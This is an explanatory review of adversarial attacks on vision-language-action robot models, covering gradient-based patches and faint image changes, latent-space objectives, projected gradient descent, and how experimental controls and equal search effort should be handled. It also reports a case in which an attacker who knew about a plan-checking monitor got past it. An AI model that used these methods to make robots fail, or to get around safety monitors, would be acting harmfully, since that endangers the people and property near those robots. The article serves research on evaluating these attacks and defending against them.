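# Digital White-Box and Physical Adversarial Attacks on Embodied AI, and the Case for Studying Latent Space First

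## How a robot acts on what its camera sees, and how an input can mislead it

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that uses sensor input to control a body, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a drone. Many of these systems depend heavily on cameras, and the neural networks that process camera images are known to be vulnerable to deliberately altered images. Someone who knows how a network responds to its input can change an image so that the network's output is badly wrong, sometimes with changes too slight for a person to notice. An error that would make a photo-labelling program give the wrong label can make a robot perform the wrong movement.

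Researchers study this weakness in two ways. Some edit the image digitally, with full access to the model. Others print a pattern, put it in front of a real camera and watch what the robot does. It isn't obvious how well the digital results predict the physical ones, or which kind of work should come first. The outcome of both kinds of attack depends on how the robot turns an image into a movement.

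### From image to movement in a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions released in 2024, is a well-known example. Researchers who study attacks still use it and models derived from it.

Suppose a robot is instructed to put a bowl on a plate. In the design that *OpenVLA* (2024) describes, an encoder divides the camera image, which is 224 by 224 pixels, into small tiles and turns each tile into a list of numbers. A much smaller network, the projector, converts these lists into the format a language model uses for words. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, then processes the converted tiles and the words of the instruction together as one sequence.

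A language model normally outputs the next word. OpenVLA reassigns 256 rarely used entries in the model's vocabulary to stand for sizes of movement. The model outputs seven of these in a row: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The robot moves, the camera takes another image, and the model runs again, about six times a second on a high-end desktop graphics card.

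Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the chain as one nested expression, which in words comes to:

movement = action head ( language model ( projector ( encoder ( image ) ), instruction ) )

The action head converts the language model's output into commands. The image enters the model only through the encoder and the projector, so any change to the image affects the robot's movement through them.

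Newer models change the later parts more than the front end. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed OpenVLA to output decimal numbers and to produce eight movements at a time, called an action chunk. In *CogACT2* (2026), the vision-language part passes its results to a separate network that generates the movements. NEO-VLA, the model in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), does change the front end. It has no separate vision encoder, and its main network processes picture and language together almost from the first layer. Findings about OpenVLA's encoder may not apply to models built this way.

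All of these models work in a closed loop, where each action changes the next image the model receives. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) organises its whole survey of learning robots around this fact. A robot that misses the bowl by a centimetre can use the next image to correct itself. The loop can also make an error worse, because a robot that knocks the bowl over then has to work from images unlike those in its training data. Chunks delay the robot's response to new images. At 20 movements a second, an eight-movement chunk runs for 0.4 seconds before a new image can affect what the robot does.

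### Latent space, and planning with a world model

An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, which locate the image as a point in a latent space. For example, a camera might take three photographs of a table: one with a red mug at the left edge, one with the mug in the same place but the lamp dimmed, and one with the lamp back up and the mug moved to the right edge. The second photograph differs from the first in almost every pixel, while the third differs only in two mug-sized areas. A good encoder for a robot nevertheless places the second photograph close to the first, because dimming the lamp changes nothing relevant to grasping, and places the third further away because the mug has moved.

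Real encoders only approximate that, and usually no single number in the list stands for "position of the mug". *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured the latent space of LeWorldModel, a small model that converts a 224-by-224 image into 192 numbers. The images came from Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a target pose. Moving the block by one pixel shifted the image's point by 0.82 on average, and moving the pusher the same distance shifted it by 0.28. Two unrelated scenes were typically 19.7 apart. Capturing 90% of the effect of moving the block took 52 dimensions.

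LeWorldModel is a world model: it predicts how a scene will change under candidate actions, so that a planner can choose among them. Where a VLA computes a movement directly, a planner of this kind searches for one. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, who built the model, describe the procedure. The user supplies a goal image, for instance the block in its target pose. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into two points. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, and for each sequence a second network, the predictor, computes step by step where the current point would move. Each sequence then gets a cost:

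cost = (distance between the predicted end point and the goal point)²

The planner keeps the best-scoring sequences, draws a new batch similar to them, and repeats. The robot executes the first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new image, and plans again.

The robot chooses its actions using only two encoded images, the predictor and a distance, without checking where the block really is. An error in either encoded image can therefore make it pursue the wrong outcome. Distance in latent space is an imperfect guide even without an attacker. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) shows such planners failing as goals get further away, because the route to a distant goal may first lead away from it.

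### LIBERO and the task success rate

Researchers need tasks with clear success criteria to find out whether an altered image makes a robot fail. Many VLA studies use tasks from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks. Each task has a written instruction, such as opening the top drawer of a cabinet and putting the bowl in it. The simulator checks logical conditions for success (the drawer is open, the bowl is inside) and ends the attempt once all of them hold. The benchmark was designed to study how robots learn one task after another without forgetting, and VLA researchers later adopted it as a general test. These researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each, performed by a simulated Franka Panda arm. Three suites vary the layout, the objects and the goal respectively, and the fourth has longer tasks.

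The task success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. OpenVLA averaged 76.5% across the four suites, and the version by Kim and colleagues averaged 97.1%. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% across 2,000 attempts, with 50 starting positions for each of 40 tasks.

Scores that high make damage easy to spot, but Gao and colleagues caution that they don't establish that a robot can follow instructions in the open world or recover from mistakes. Results on *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) support this caution. It contains 10,030 variants of the tasks with seven kinds of ordinary change, which *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) lists as camera pose, robot state, language, lighting, background, sensor noise and layout. The MachEmbodied-U0 model that scored 99.0% on the standard tasks scored 82.5% on these variants, with no attacker involved. A fall in success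 after someone alters an image therefore proves little by itself, since an ordinary disturbance might have caused the same fall.

### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial input is one that someone has optimised to make a model fail, usually with the help of a gradient. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per pixel, that gives how much a chosen output, such as how far left the gripper moves, would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Together, these numbers give the direction in which a small change to the image changes the output most. An attacker computes gradients as developers do in training, but uses them to adjust the image instead of the model's parameters.

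Suppose that brightening three pixels by one unit each changes the output by +0.2, −0.5 and +0.1 respectively. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 4 units raises the output most by brightening the first and third by 4 units and darkening the second by 4, which adds 4 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 3.2. Brightening all three by 4 units changes the output by only −0.8, because the effects partly cancel.

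Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that hardly perceptible changes to an image could make classifiers mislabel it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) traced the effect to many tiny changes adding up. They showed that a single step along the sign of each gradient entry, as in the three-pixel example, takes little computation and is often enough to make a classifier mislabel an image.

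Their argument also explains why ordinary noise is weak. A 224-by-224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers. If a model's output responded equally strongly and in strict proportion to each of them, an attacker who nudged every number in the direction given by the gradient would produce 150,528 small effects with the same sign. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel, typically leaving a total about as large as 388 of them, the square root of 150,528. The optimised change would therefore have about 388 times the effect of noise of the same size. Real networks are not that simple, so the figure is only an illustration.

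Experiments point the same way, though. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Optimised changes of roughly one-sixteenth that strength brought accuracy to 0%. (They searched for the smallest changes that would do this, so the telling number is the one-sixteenth.)

### Faint changes and visible patches

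Most attacks that optimise an image take one of two forms. Both leave the model unchanged, unlike attacks that tamper with its training data. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) surveys all of these attacks.

One form of misleading input changes every pixel slightly. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers usually write the budget as a fraction of 255. At ε = 4/255, the attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124, and a value of 2 to anything from 0 to 6, since values can't go below 0.

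When Bhosikar and colleagues altered only the goal image, within this budget, the Push-T planner's success rate over 300 episodes fell from 87% to 32%. Random noise of twice the size had a negligible effect. The noise run is a matched control, a test that uses random noise or an ordinary object of at least comparable size or strength. Such a control shows whether the optimised content causes the failure.

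The other form is the adversarial patch, a visible, bounded region of the image whose content somebody has optimised. (It is unrelated to the encoder's tiles, which papers also call "patches".) Here the budget limits area. Pixels inside the patch can take any value, and pixels outside it stay unchanged. A 50-by-50-pixel patch covers 5% of a 224-by-224 image. It would not meet the classical definition of an adversarial example, which requires the altered image to look natural and stay close to the original. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses that definition. But a person can print a patch and stick it on a surface, which is not easy to do with a faint change spread over the whole camera image.

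An adversarial patch can make a robot fail even after the patch is removed, because the robot has to continue from wherever its wrong movements left it. A classifier returns to its normal answer once it receives a clean image. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond Patch Removal*, using the model by Kim and colleagues on LIBERO's long tasks. They pasted an optimised patch into the simulated camera images, removed it, and let the unchanged model continue. After the patch had disturbed the movements for five chunks, or two seconds, the robot completed the task in 36.2% of 69 episodes, compared with 95.7% after a patch of the same size and position with random content.

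Covering part of the image therefore explains little of the loss, and the size of the movement errors doesn't explain much of it either. Wu and colleagues added errors to an unpatched robot's movements that were as large as those the patch caused. The robot still completed 89.9% of the tasks when the errors pointed in random directions, and 87.0% when they kept one direction throughout an episode. The optimised patch pushed the robot into situations that were harder to recover from than those that errors of that size normally produce.

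## What "digital", "physical", "white-box" and "latent-space" mean

Wu and colleagues used a patch that could be printed, but they added it in software, and the robot was simulated too. A paper might call this attack physical because the patch is printable, or digital because everything was done on a computer.

The usual contrast between "digital white-box" and "physical" attacks also merges four questions that need separate answers: what the attacker knows, whether the attacker changes the image data or the scene, where researchers measure the outcome, and whether the attack's objective concerns the robot's action or the model's internal representation.

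### What the attacker knows

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) define the two extremes of an attacker's access to a model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, weights, internal values and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs.

Grey-box access lies between these, but papers draw the boundaries differently. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) calls its attacker grey-box because it has the weights and gradients of OpenVLA's encoder and projector, but not those of the language model or the action head. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker only a publicly released encoder and describes this as white-box access to the encoder. Bhosikar and colleagues also use "white-box" for their goal-image attack, which uses only LeWorldModel's encoder. So a "grey-box" attacker in one paper can have more access than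 a "white-box" attacker in another. It is clearer to name the parts of the model whose gradients the attacker has.

An attacker may need access only to the encoder, because developers reuse public encoders. The TAPDreamer patch attacks world action models, which learn to predict scene changes and robot actions together. Xuanyu Lu and colleagues optimised one patch on six images from a single task, without querying the model that controlled the robot. In simulation, the patch cut that model's success rate over 40 LIBERO tasks from 97.65% to 0%, while a random patch of the same size in the same place left it at 81.45%. The same patch, unchanged, also cut the success rates of two versions of another model to 1.45% and 1.00%.

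Many attackers have gradients for a surrogate model they can access, but not for the victim, the model they want to mislead. Their attacks are white-box on the surrogate and black-box on the victim. *When Robots Obey the Patch*, by Hui Lu and colleagues, uses this approach.

### Whether the change enters the image data or the scene

A digital attack changes image data after capture, or changes a stored or simulated image. A physical attack changes the scene, so that its effect must pass through a real camera. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, draw a similar line and record the attacker's access separately. Their table of 29 attacks on visual perception contains every combination:

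| | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 12 | 8 |
| Black-box | 3 | 6 |

An attack can be both white-box and physical. For example, an attacker might use the victim model's gradients to compute a pattern, which makes the attack white-box, and then print the pattern to get it to the model, which makes the attack physical.

The survey by Li and colleagues uses "physical" more broadly than the definition above. It lists the driving simulator CARLA as the dataset for three of the attacks in its physical column. In a simulator, a researcher can repaint an object and have the software render it from every viewpoint, which is more demanding than pasting a patch onto finished images. But this involves no printer, lens or sensor, so the attack is still digital under the stricter definition.

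A patch pasted into simulator images is digital too, even if someone could print it. Yan and colleagues describe one of their patches, which made the robot fail in every attempt, as physically attached to the robot's arm. But they ran all their experiments in simulation, and their formula inserts the patch into a fixed region of the image. A sticker on a real arm would shift, turn and change size in the picture as the arm moved. Moving a patch can make it much less effective. The robot failed every attempt when Xuanyu Lu and colleagues left the TAPDreamer patch where they had optimised it, but succeeded in 93.5% to 95% of attempts when they moved the finished patch to the other corners of the same camera view.

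Some digital attacks are a threat even if they wouldn't survive printing. A planner's goal image may be a stored file, and anyone who can overwrite it can set its pixels exactly. The survey also lists an attack called HitM, which intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. The practical obstacle in such cases is getting write access, which depends more on ordinary computer security than on lighting or viewpoint.

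Attacks that edit the live camera stream also face a time limit. The ADVLA attack computes a new change for every image, and each optimisation step takes about 0.06 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. Six steps take about 0.36 seconds, while OpenVLA processes a new image roughly every 0.17 seconds. A simulator can be paused until the computation finishes, but on a robot that kept processing images at that rate, the altered image would arrive about two images late.

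### Where researchers measure the outcome

Researchers can test an attack by comparing the model's outputs with and without it, by running the whole task in a simulator, or by running the task on a real robot. An attack can change the outputs a lot without making the task fail.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason why an attack can change the model's output at every step while the robot stays almost on course. OpenVLA chooses from 256 movement sizes, and neighbouring sizes differ by only about 0.007 on the model's scale. An attack that always pushes the choice to a neighbouring size therefore barely changes the robot's movement.

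Even a large change to the output can be harmless if the task doesn't depend on it. Wang and colleagues optimised patches to hold one part of the movement at zero. In simulation, 99.5% of attempts failed when they targeted the gripper's position along one axis, compared with 67.6% when they targeted its rotation about that axis. The failure rate for rotation was only 37.4% in the LIBERO suite that varies the objects. They attribute the difference to tasks, such as grasping a bowl, that don't require that rotation.

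An attack tested on a real robot isn't necessarily physical. Xuanyu Lu and colleagues also report trials on an SO-101, a small robot arm that had to put a banana in a bowl. With the TAPDreamer patch, success fell from 92% to 0% for one model and from 80% to 20% for another, in 50 trials per model and condition. They don't say whether they printed the patch or inserted it into the camera feed. The paper's ethics statement adds to the confusion by placing all experiments in simulation and describing the attacks as edits to the model's input images. These trials therefore aren't evidence that the patch works when printed.

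### What the attack optimises

The quantity an attacker optimises can be an error in the robot's movement or a change in the model's internal numbers. The ADVLA attack uses the second kind of objective. It compares the projector's output for the altered image with its output for the clean one:

loss = 1 − cosine similarity ( features of altered image, features of clean image )

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker changes the pixels to increase the loss, whose formula does not include any movement. In LIBERO, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 23.5% to 90.7% at a budget of 4/255 with four optimisation steps. With six steps, OpenVLA failed every attempt. Random noise within the same budget gave a failure rate of about 25%.

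This objective pushes the representation away from the correct one without specifying where it should go. The TAPDreamer objective does the same with the encoder's output. The goal-image attack on LeWorldModel instead pushes the representation toward the encoded image of a false scene the attacker has chosen.

The table below classifies six studies by all four questions. The study by Wang and colleagues has two rows because its simulator and real-robot tests differ.

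| Study | Access to the attacked model | Where the change enters | Where the outcome is measured | What the attack optimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, simulator tests | Full for the model used to make the patch, none for the others | Simulated images | Model outputs and simulator | Action |
| Wang and colleagues, robot-arm test | Not stated | Scene | Real robot | Action |
| Zhang and colleagues (ADVLA) | Encoder and projector | Simulated images | Simulator | Internal representation |
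| Xuanyu Lu and colleagues (TAPDreamer) | Encoder | Simulated images; not stated for the real arm | Simulator and real robot | Internal representation |
| Hui Lu and colleagues | None; gradients from a surrogate | Simulated images | Simulator | Internal representation |
| Bhosikar and colleagues | Encoder | Stored goal image or simulated camera images | Simulator | Internal representation |
| Yan and colleagues, arm patch | Full | Simulated images | Simulator | Action |

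Only one row clearly involves a change to a real scene. It differs from most of the others in several columns, so a gap between its result and theirs could have several causes.

### What Wang and colleagues meant by "physical"

The study by Wang and colleagues appeared in 2025 at ICCV, a major computer-vision conference. Researchers have compared the table's four other patch or image attacks on robots' action models with its methods. These comparisons have spread the study's vocabulary, including its unusual use of the word "physical".

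The patches cover 5% of the image, and Wang and colleagues optimised them for three objectives:

- The action-discrepancy attack (UADA) finds the end of the permitted range that is furthest from the correct movement and pulls the model's output towards it. If the range runs from −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2, the attack pulls towards −1.
- The position-aware attack (UPA) turns the gripper's direction of travel away from the correct one.
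- The targeted attack (TMA) pulls the output towards a value the attacker has chosen, such as zero.

For comparison they adapted a standard attack on classifiers, which makes the correct choice less likely but ignores how far off the replacement is. They also tested patches with random content. These are the average failure rates across four LIBERO suites, with 500 attempts per suite, for attacks on the three numbers that control the gripper's position:

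| Patch | "Simulation" setting | "Physical" setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random content | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Adapted classifier attack | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| Action-discrepancy attack | 100% | 100% |
| Position-aware attack | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Targeted attack, values set to zero | 100% | 86.6% |

Both columns are LIBERO simulator scores, although the headings suggest that the right-hand column came from a real robot. For the "simulation" setting, Wang and colleagues optimised the patches on simulated images, using an OpenVLA model trained further on LIBERO's long tasks. For the "physical" setting, they used the original OpenVLA and BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 recorded demonstrations by real robots. They then pasted both sets of patches into simulated camera images. The no-patch rate is the same in both columns, and so is the random-patch rate, as expected if the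 test is the same.

"Physical" here describes the images used to make the patch; the test involves no printed patch and no camera filming one. The column measures how well patches made with the original model and real recordings transfer to related models in a simulator. This is a harder test than the one in the left-hand column, and the lower failure rates for three of the four optimised patches reflect that.

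Results from the "physical" setting also show that measuring output errors is a poor substitute for counting failed tasks. Wang and colleagues expressed each movement error as a percentage of the largest error possible. The position-aware attack produced a larger average error than the adapted classifier attack (26.9% against 23.8%) but caused fewer task failures (70.7% against 78.8%).

Hui Lu and colleagues continued this usage. Their main results table has "Simulated" and "Physical" columns, both of which contain LIBERO success rates, and the scores without a patch are again identical in both columns.

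In the abstract of the conference version, Wang and colleagues say that the attack works "in both digital and physical environments". Their evidence for the physical claim is a separate test on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a webcam in a fixed position. The instructions included putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright. Wang and colleagues used only tasks that the model could do without the patch, and report that about 43% of 100 trials failed with it.

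The drop from 100% to 43% can't be attributed to printing and the camera alone, because the robot, the tasks, the viewpoint and the rule for choosing trials also changed. Wang and colleagues report no random-patch trials on the arm, so ordinary distraction could account for some of the failures.

The 100% figure also does not carry over to other kinds of model. When Wang and colleagues tried their patches on LLaRA, a different VLA, the most effective patch at each of four difficulty levels raised the failure rate by only 6 to 15 percentage points. Xuanyu Lu and colleagues later tried an action-discrepancy patch on a world action model, which succeeded in 75.85% of attempts, not far below the 81.45% with a random patch.

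### Three meanings of "latent-space attack"

"Latent-space attack" can mean an attack that changes pixels to reach an internal target. Bhosikar and colleagues' attack, TAPDreamer and ADVLA all work this way. The abstract of *ADVLA* describes perturbations applied directly to the features, but the paper's algorithm changes only the image and uses the features to define the objective.

It can also mean changing the internal values directly while the model runs. This requires control of the software, and a person with that much control could probably alter the motor commands as well, so direct changes are more useful as experiments than as attacks. Xuanyu Lu and colleagues ran a model with the TAPDreamer patch in view, but restored the encoder's attention to what it had been for the clean image. Attention lets information from one region of an image affect the encoding of other regions. About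 33% of the change in the encoder's output remained, as did 32% of the change in the robot's commands. For a random patch, the same procedure left the change in the encoder's output essentially intact.

In its loosest sense, "latent-space attack" covers any altered image that shifts the model's internal values. The action-discrepancy patch would qualify, although its objective concerns only movements. So would every other image attack that succeeds against OpenVLA, because the image can affect the action only through the encoder. This definition is therefore too broad to distinguish latent-space attacks from other successful image attacks.

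Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*. Their survey covers 58 attack records collected up to August 2026 and sorts them by where the attacker first gets in. An attack belongs primarily under internal representations only if it directly targets something like hidden values, attention or the match between image and text. If malicious input changes those things along the way, the survey records a downstream effect. An attack can enter through one category and target another. TRAP, for example, uses a patch that enters through the camera and targets the reasoning steps a VLA writes out before acting.

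Liu and colleagues warn that without evidence about causes, the category could become "an unfalsifiable catch-all". Researchers can test a claim about the latent space by naming the internal quantity that should change, comparing its change with the change under a matched control, and checking whether undoing the change restores the robot's behaviour. The term "latent-space study" is best reserved for work that measures or deliberately targets the internal representation.

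Yan and colleagues claim more than such evidence supports. One of their attacks disrupts the match between parts of the image and words of the instruction, and the robot failed in more than 95% of attempts on average. They conclude that breaking this match is both sufficient and necessary for failure. The result at most supports "sufficient". To establish "necessary", they would have to show that attacks don't cause failures while the match is intact. It is also unclear whether the attack's objective was purely internal, because one passage of the paper includes a movement error in it and the formula doesn't.

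The attention experiment with the TAPDreamer patch is stronger evidence, because undoing a specific internal change removed about two-thirds of the change in the robot's commands. Xuanyu Lu and colleagues measured only the commands, though, not whether the robot completed its task.

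## What a digital attack with full gradient access measures

Nearly all the optimised images and patches described so far are approximate solutions to one problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out for image classifiers, and researchers who attack robots use the same form:

maximise loss ( image + change ) over every change in the allowed set

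The loss measures how bad the model's output is, for instance by the distance between the correct movement and the one the model produces. The allowed set contains every change the attacker may make, such as all faint changes within a budget ε, or all possible contents of a patch in a fixed place. Gradient access helps the attacker search this set but doesn't enlarge it.

### How projected gradient descent searches

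Neural networks respond to their inputs too irregularly for anyone to solve this problem exactly, so attackers settle for a search. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Move each value a small step up where its gradient is positive, and down where it is negative.
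4. Move any value that has left the allowed set back to the nearest allowed one. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2 with the altered image.

As a formula, one round is:

new image = projection ( current image + step × sign ( gradient at the current image ) )

Projected gradient descent is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the budget is 4 units and each step is 3. The first step takes the value to 123. The second would take it to 126, which exceeds the budget, so the projection returns it to 124. If the other pixels have changed enough to turn this pixel's gradient negative, the third step takes it down to 121. The single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues can't make that correction, because it uses only the gradient at the original image.

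PGD can still stop at a local maximum, where no small adjustment raises the loss but a quite different change to the image would. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They concluded that changes with a much higher loss are hard to find with gradients, but they didn't rule out that some exist.

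Attackers often compute a change on recorded images, but unlike a classifier, a robot can move differently because of the change and reach positions the recordings don't contain. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that try to make a robot carry out a task other than the one it was given. In one scene, three changes closely reproduced the movements the attacker wanted on recorded images but failed once the robot was moving, while a fourth that matched those movements less closely on the recordings succeeded.

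The fourth came from TRACO, a method that repeatedly runs the robot under the current change and recomputes the desired movements for the positions it reaches. With whole-image changes, TRACO raised the attack's average success on five VLAs from 46.9% to 85.2%. Ye and colleagues give timings for one model, on which TRACO took about 89 minutes per task, compared with 396.

### What a successful attack proves, and what a failed one leaves open

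A successful attack proves that there is an input, within the stated limits, on which the model fails. This proof applies only to the model tested. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) optimised patches that made the VLA π0 fail nearly all the simulated tasks it could otherwise complete. Patches made for π0 caused its successor, π0.5, to fail at most 8.9% of the tasks.

Average accuracy can also hide the images that are easiest to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that keeps 90% accuracy under attack at a budget of 4/255. That figure gives no information about those images, so the paper proposes searching for them deliberately and treats a failure at a smaller budget as more severe.

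A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because either no damaging change exists within the limits or the search missed it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) was written after better attacks had broken most published defences. Its recommended checks include doubling the number of search steps to see whether the success rate still rises, and loosening the limits until the attack succeeds every time.

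The results on π0.5 illustrate the problem. This model, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses flow matching: it starts with random numbers in place of a chunk of movements and refines them over several steps. At each step, a network computes a velocity, which gives the direction and rate at which the numbers should change:

next numbers = current numbers + step length × velocity ( current numbers, image, instruction, robot state )

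Tae and Lee attacked π0.5 with patches of one size, pasted into the simulated view from the robot's wrist camera. They used the same number of PGD steps for every objective and measured the share of normally solvable tasks that each patch caused to fail.

| Patch | Tasks broken |
|---|---|
| Random content | 6.5% |
| Optimised to disturb the encoded image | 1.5% |
| Optimised to change the final movements | 30.5% |
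| Optimised to change the first velocity | 99.3% |

A researcher who had tried only the encoded-image objective would have found π0.5 less sensitive to an optimised patch than to a random one, and might have called the model robust. Even the 30.5% figure is misleading, because on one set of tasks the three runs behind it averaged 33.0% with a standard deviation of 47.4 points. That spread fits one run in which the attack nearly always succeeded and two in which it almost never did.

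Weak searches can also put models in the wrong order. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, compared three VLAs on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT, the model by Kim and colleagues, goes straight from image to movement. DeepThinkVLA writes out a plan first. RD-VLA refines an internal representation 12 times before acting. These are the success rates, each over 600 episodes:

| Change to the camera image | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
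|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Strong random noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| One gradient step, 8/255 | 83.5% | 55.8% | 65.2% |
| Ten PGD steps, 8/255 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT looks much more robust than DeepThinkVLA under a single gradient step, but less robust under ten steps with the same budget. Trinh and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA-OFT's loss curves sharply, so that the gradient at the original image becomes unreliable after a small change to the image. An attack that used no gradients and only 100 queries left OpenVLA-OFT at 95.5%, which overstates its robustness even more than the single step does. The 65.2% for RD-VLA isn't a white-box result, because the images were computed on DeepThinkVLA.

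RD-VLA is fragile even without an attacker. It magnified errors in the image by practically the same amount after 8 rounds of refinement as after 12, so the cause seems to be something in the design other than errors growing with each round. The experiment tested only one model of each kind, so it can't show that internal reasoning makes VLAs fragile in general.

### Controls and equal effort

Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes of the permitted size per image as a matched control. Robot studies can't run nearly that many because each try takes a whole episode, but even a few random runs are informative. On the LIBERO suite with the longest tasks, Tae and Lee's random patch alone made π0.5 fail at 11.4% of what it could normally do.

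Before clipping, the noise in the table by Trinh and colleagues is roughly six times as large as any change within the 8/255 budget. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 89.0% of tasks with the noise, against 18.2% under PGD, so the size of the change can't explain the failures.

A fair comparison also requires the attacks to use equal compute. An attack that runs for 40 steps may beat one that runs for 10 just because it searched longer, even if its objective is no better. Unequal compute is not a problem when the winning attack used less, as TRACO did.

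Tests of defences need the same care. Trinh and colleagues tested a monitor that checks whether the object in DeepThinkVLA's written plan matches the one in the instruction. When they swapped the object in the plan, the monitor rated the corrupted plan as more suspicious than a clean one 99.6% of the time. An attacker who knew about the monitor and put the correct name back into the corrupted plan reduced that to 49.3%, no better than chance.

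They also combined the text monitor with one that looks for unusual movements. Under PGD, the combination appeared to raise task success by 24.6 percentage points over the text monitor alone, but only because the text monitor's threshold made it halt 40–67% of episodes with no attack. When both were set to the same false-alarm rate, the robot completed 42.2% of tasks with the combination, 48.8% with the text monitor alone, and 49.8% with no monitor.

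### One changed term in an attack on π0.5

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) took these precautions when comparing two attacks on π0.5 in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*. They describe the comparison as a mechanism analysis of a single architecture.

Visual-PGD and TPCA both add a faint change to the whole camera image and recompute it each time the robot plans its next five movements. Visual-PGD is designed mainly to shift those movements away from the ones the model would have produced for the clean image. TPCA adds a term to this objective that rewards changes in the velocity at every refinement step. Both attacks run for 40 PGD steps with the same budget and no restarts.

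The added term is related to the final movements. If the clean and attacked computations start from the same random numbers, the shift in the final movements is the average of the velocity shifts over all steps, so shifts in opposite directions cancel. The added term averages only the sizes of the velocity shifts, so it also rewards shifts that cancel before the robot moves. The attack could therefore have used part of its budget on shifts that didn't change the final movements.

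In the results on the main task, the drop is the success rate without the attack minus the success rate with it, and the shift measures how far the attack moved the model's output:

| Budget | Drop, TPCA | Drop, Visual-PGD | Shift, TPCA | Shift, Visual-PGD | Valid seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 9 |
| 2/255 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.43 | 0.94 | 9 |
| 1/255 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 8 |

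At 3/255, random noise caused no drop. Neither did a third optimised attack, which penalised large changes and so never used enough of the budget. This was another failed search, since two other attacks defeated the same model almost every time. Search length also mattered, as earlier runs with only three steps caused a drop of about 0.07, even with larger budgets and the added term.

Pan and colleagues started with ten random seeds and excluded any for which the robot, when not attacked, succeeded in less than 80% of attempts. They set this rule in advance and chose the weight of the added term on separate seeds. Across the three budgets, TPCA produced the larger shift in 25 of 26 paired comparisons, with p-values between 0.002 and 0.004.

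Those p-values are for the shift, not the drop in task success. The drops do not differ at 3/255, and at 2/255 they differ by only 0.04, while the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.14. Only the gap at 1/255 looks substantial, and it rests on few episodes. Pan and colleagues report three trials per seed, but their per-seed drops come in steps of 0.2, which would require five. With five trials, the drops at 1/255 would be about 15 and 7 fewer successes out of 40.

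Two further tasks gave weaker results. At 2/255, TPCA reduced success by 0.35 on one task and 0.47 on the other, compared with 0.22 and 0.43 for Visual-PGD. At 1/255, the drops were 0.02 and 0.05 for TPCA and zero on both tasks for Visual-PGD. The larger shift still appeared in all 32 paired comparisons. At the same budget, π0.5 lost nearly all its success on one task and about a third on another, so the budget at which it fails depends on the task.

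The two attacks use the same model, tasks, seeds, budget and number of steps, so the extra shift must come from the added term. A comparison with an attack from another paper would have changed several of these at once. However, the listed settings give both attacks two small terms that also involve the intermediate steps. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a strong term of this kind, and Visual-PGD doesn't test an attack on the final movements alone.

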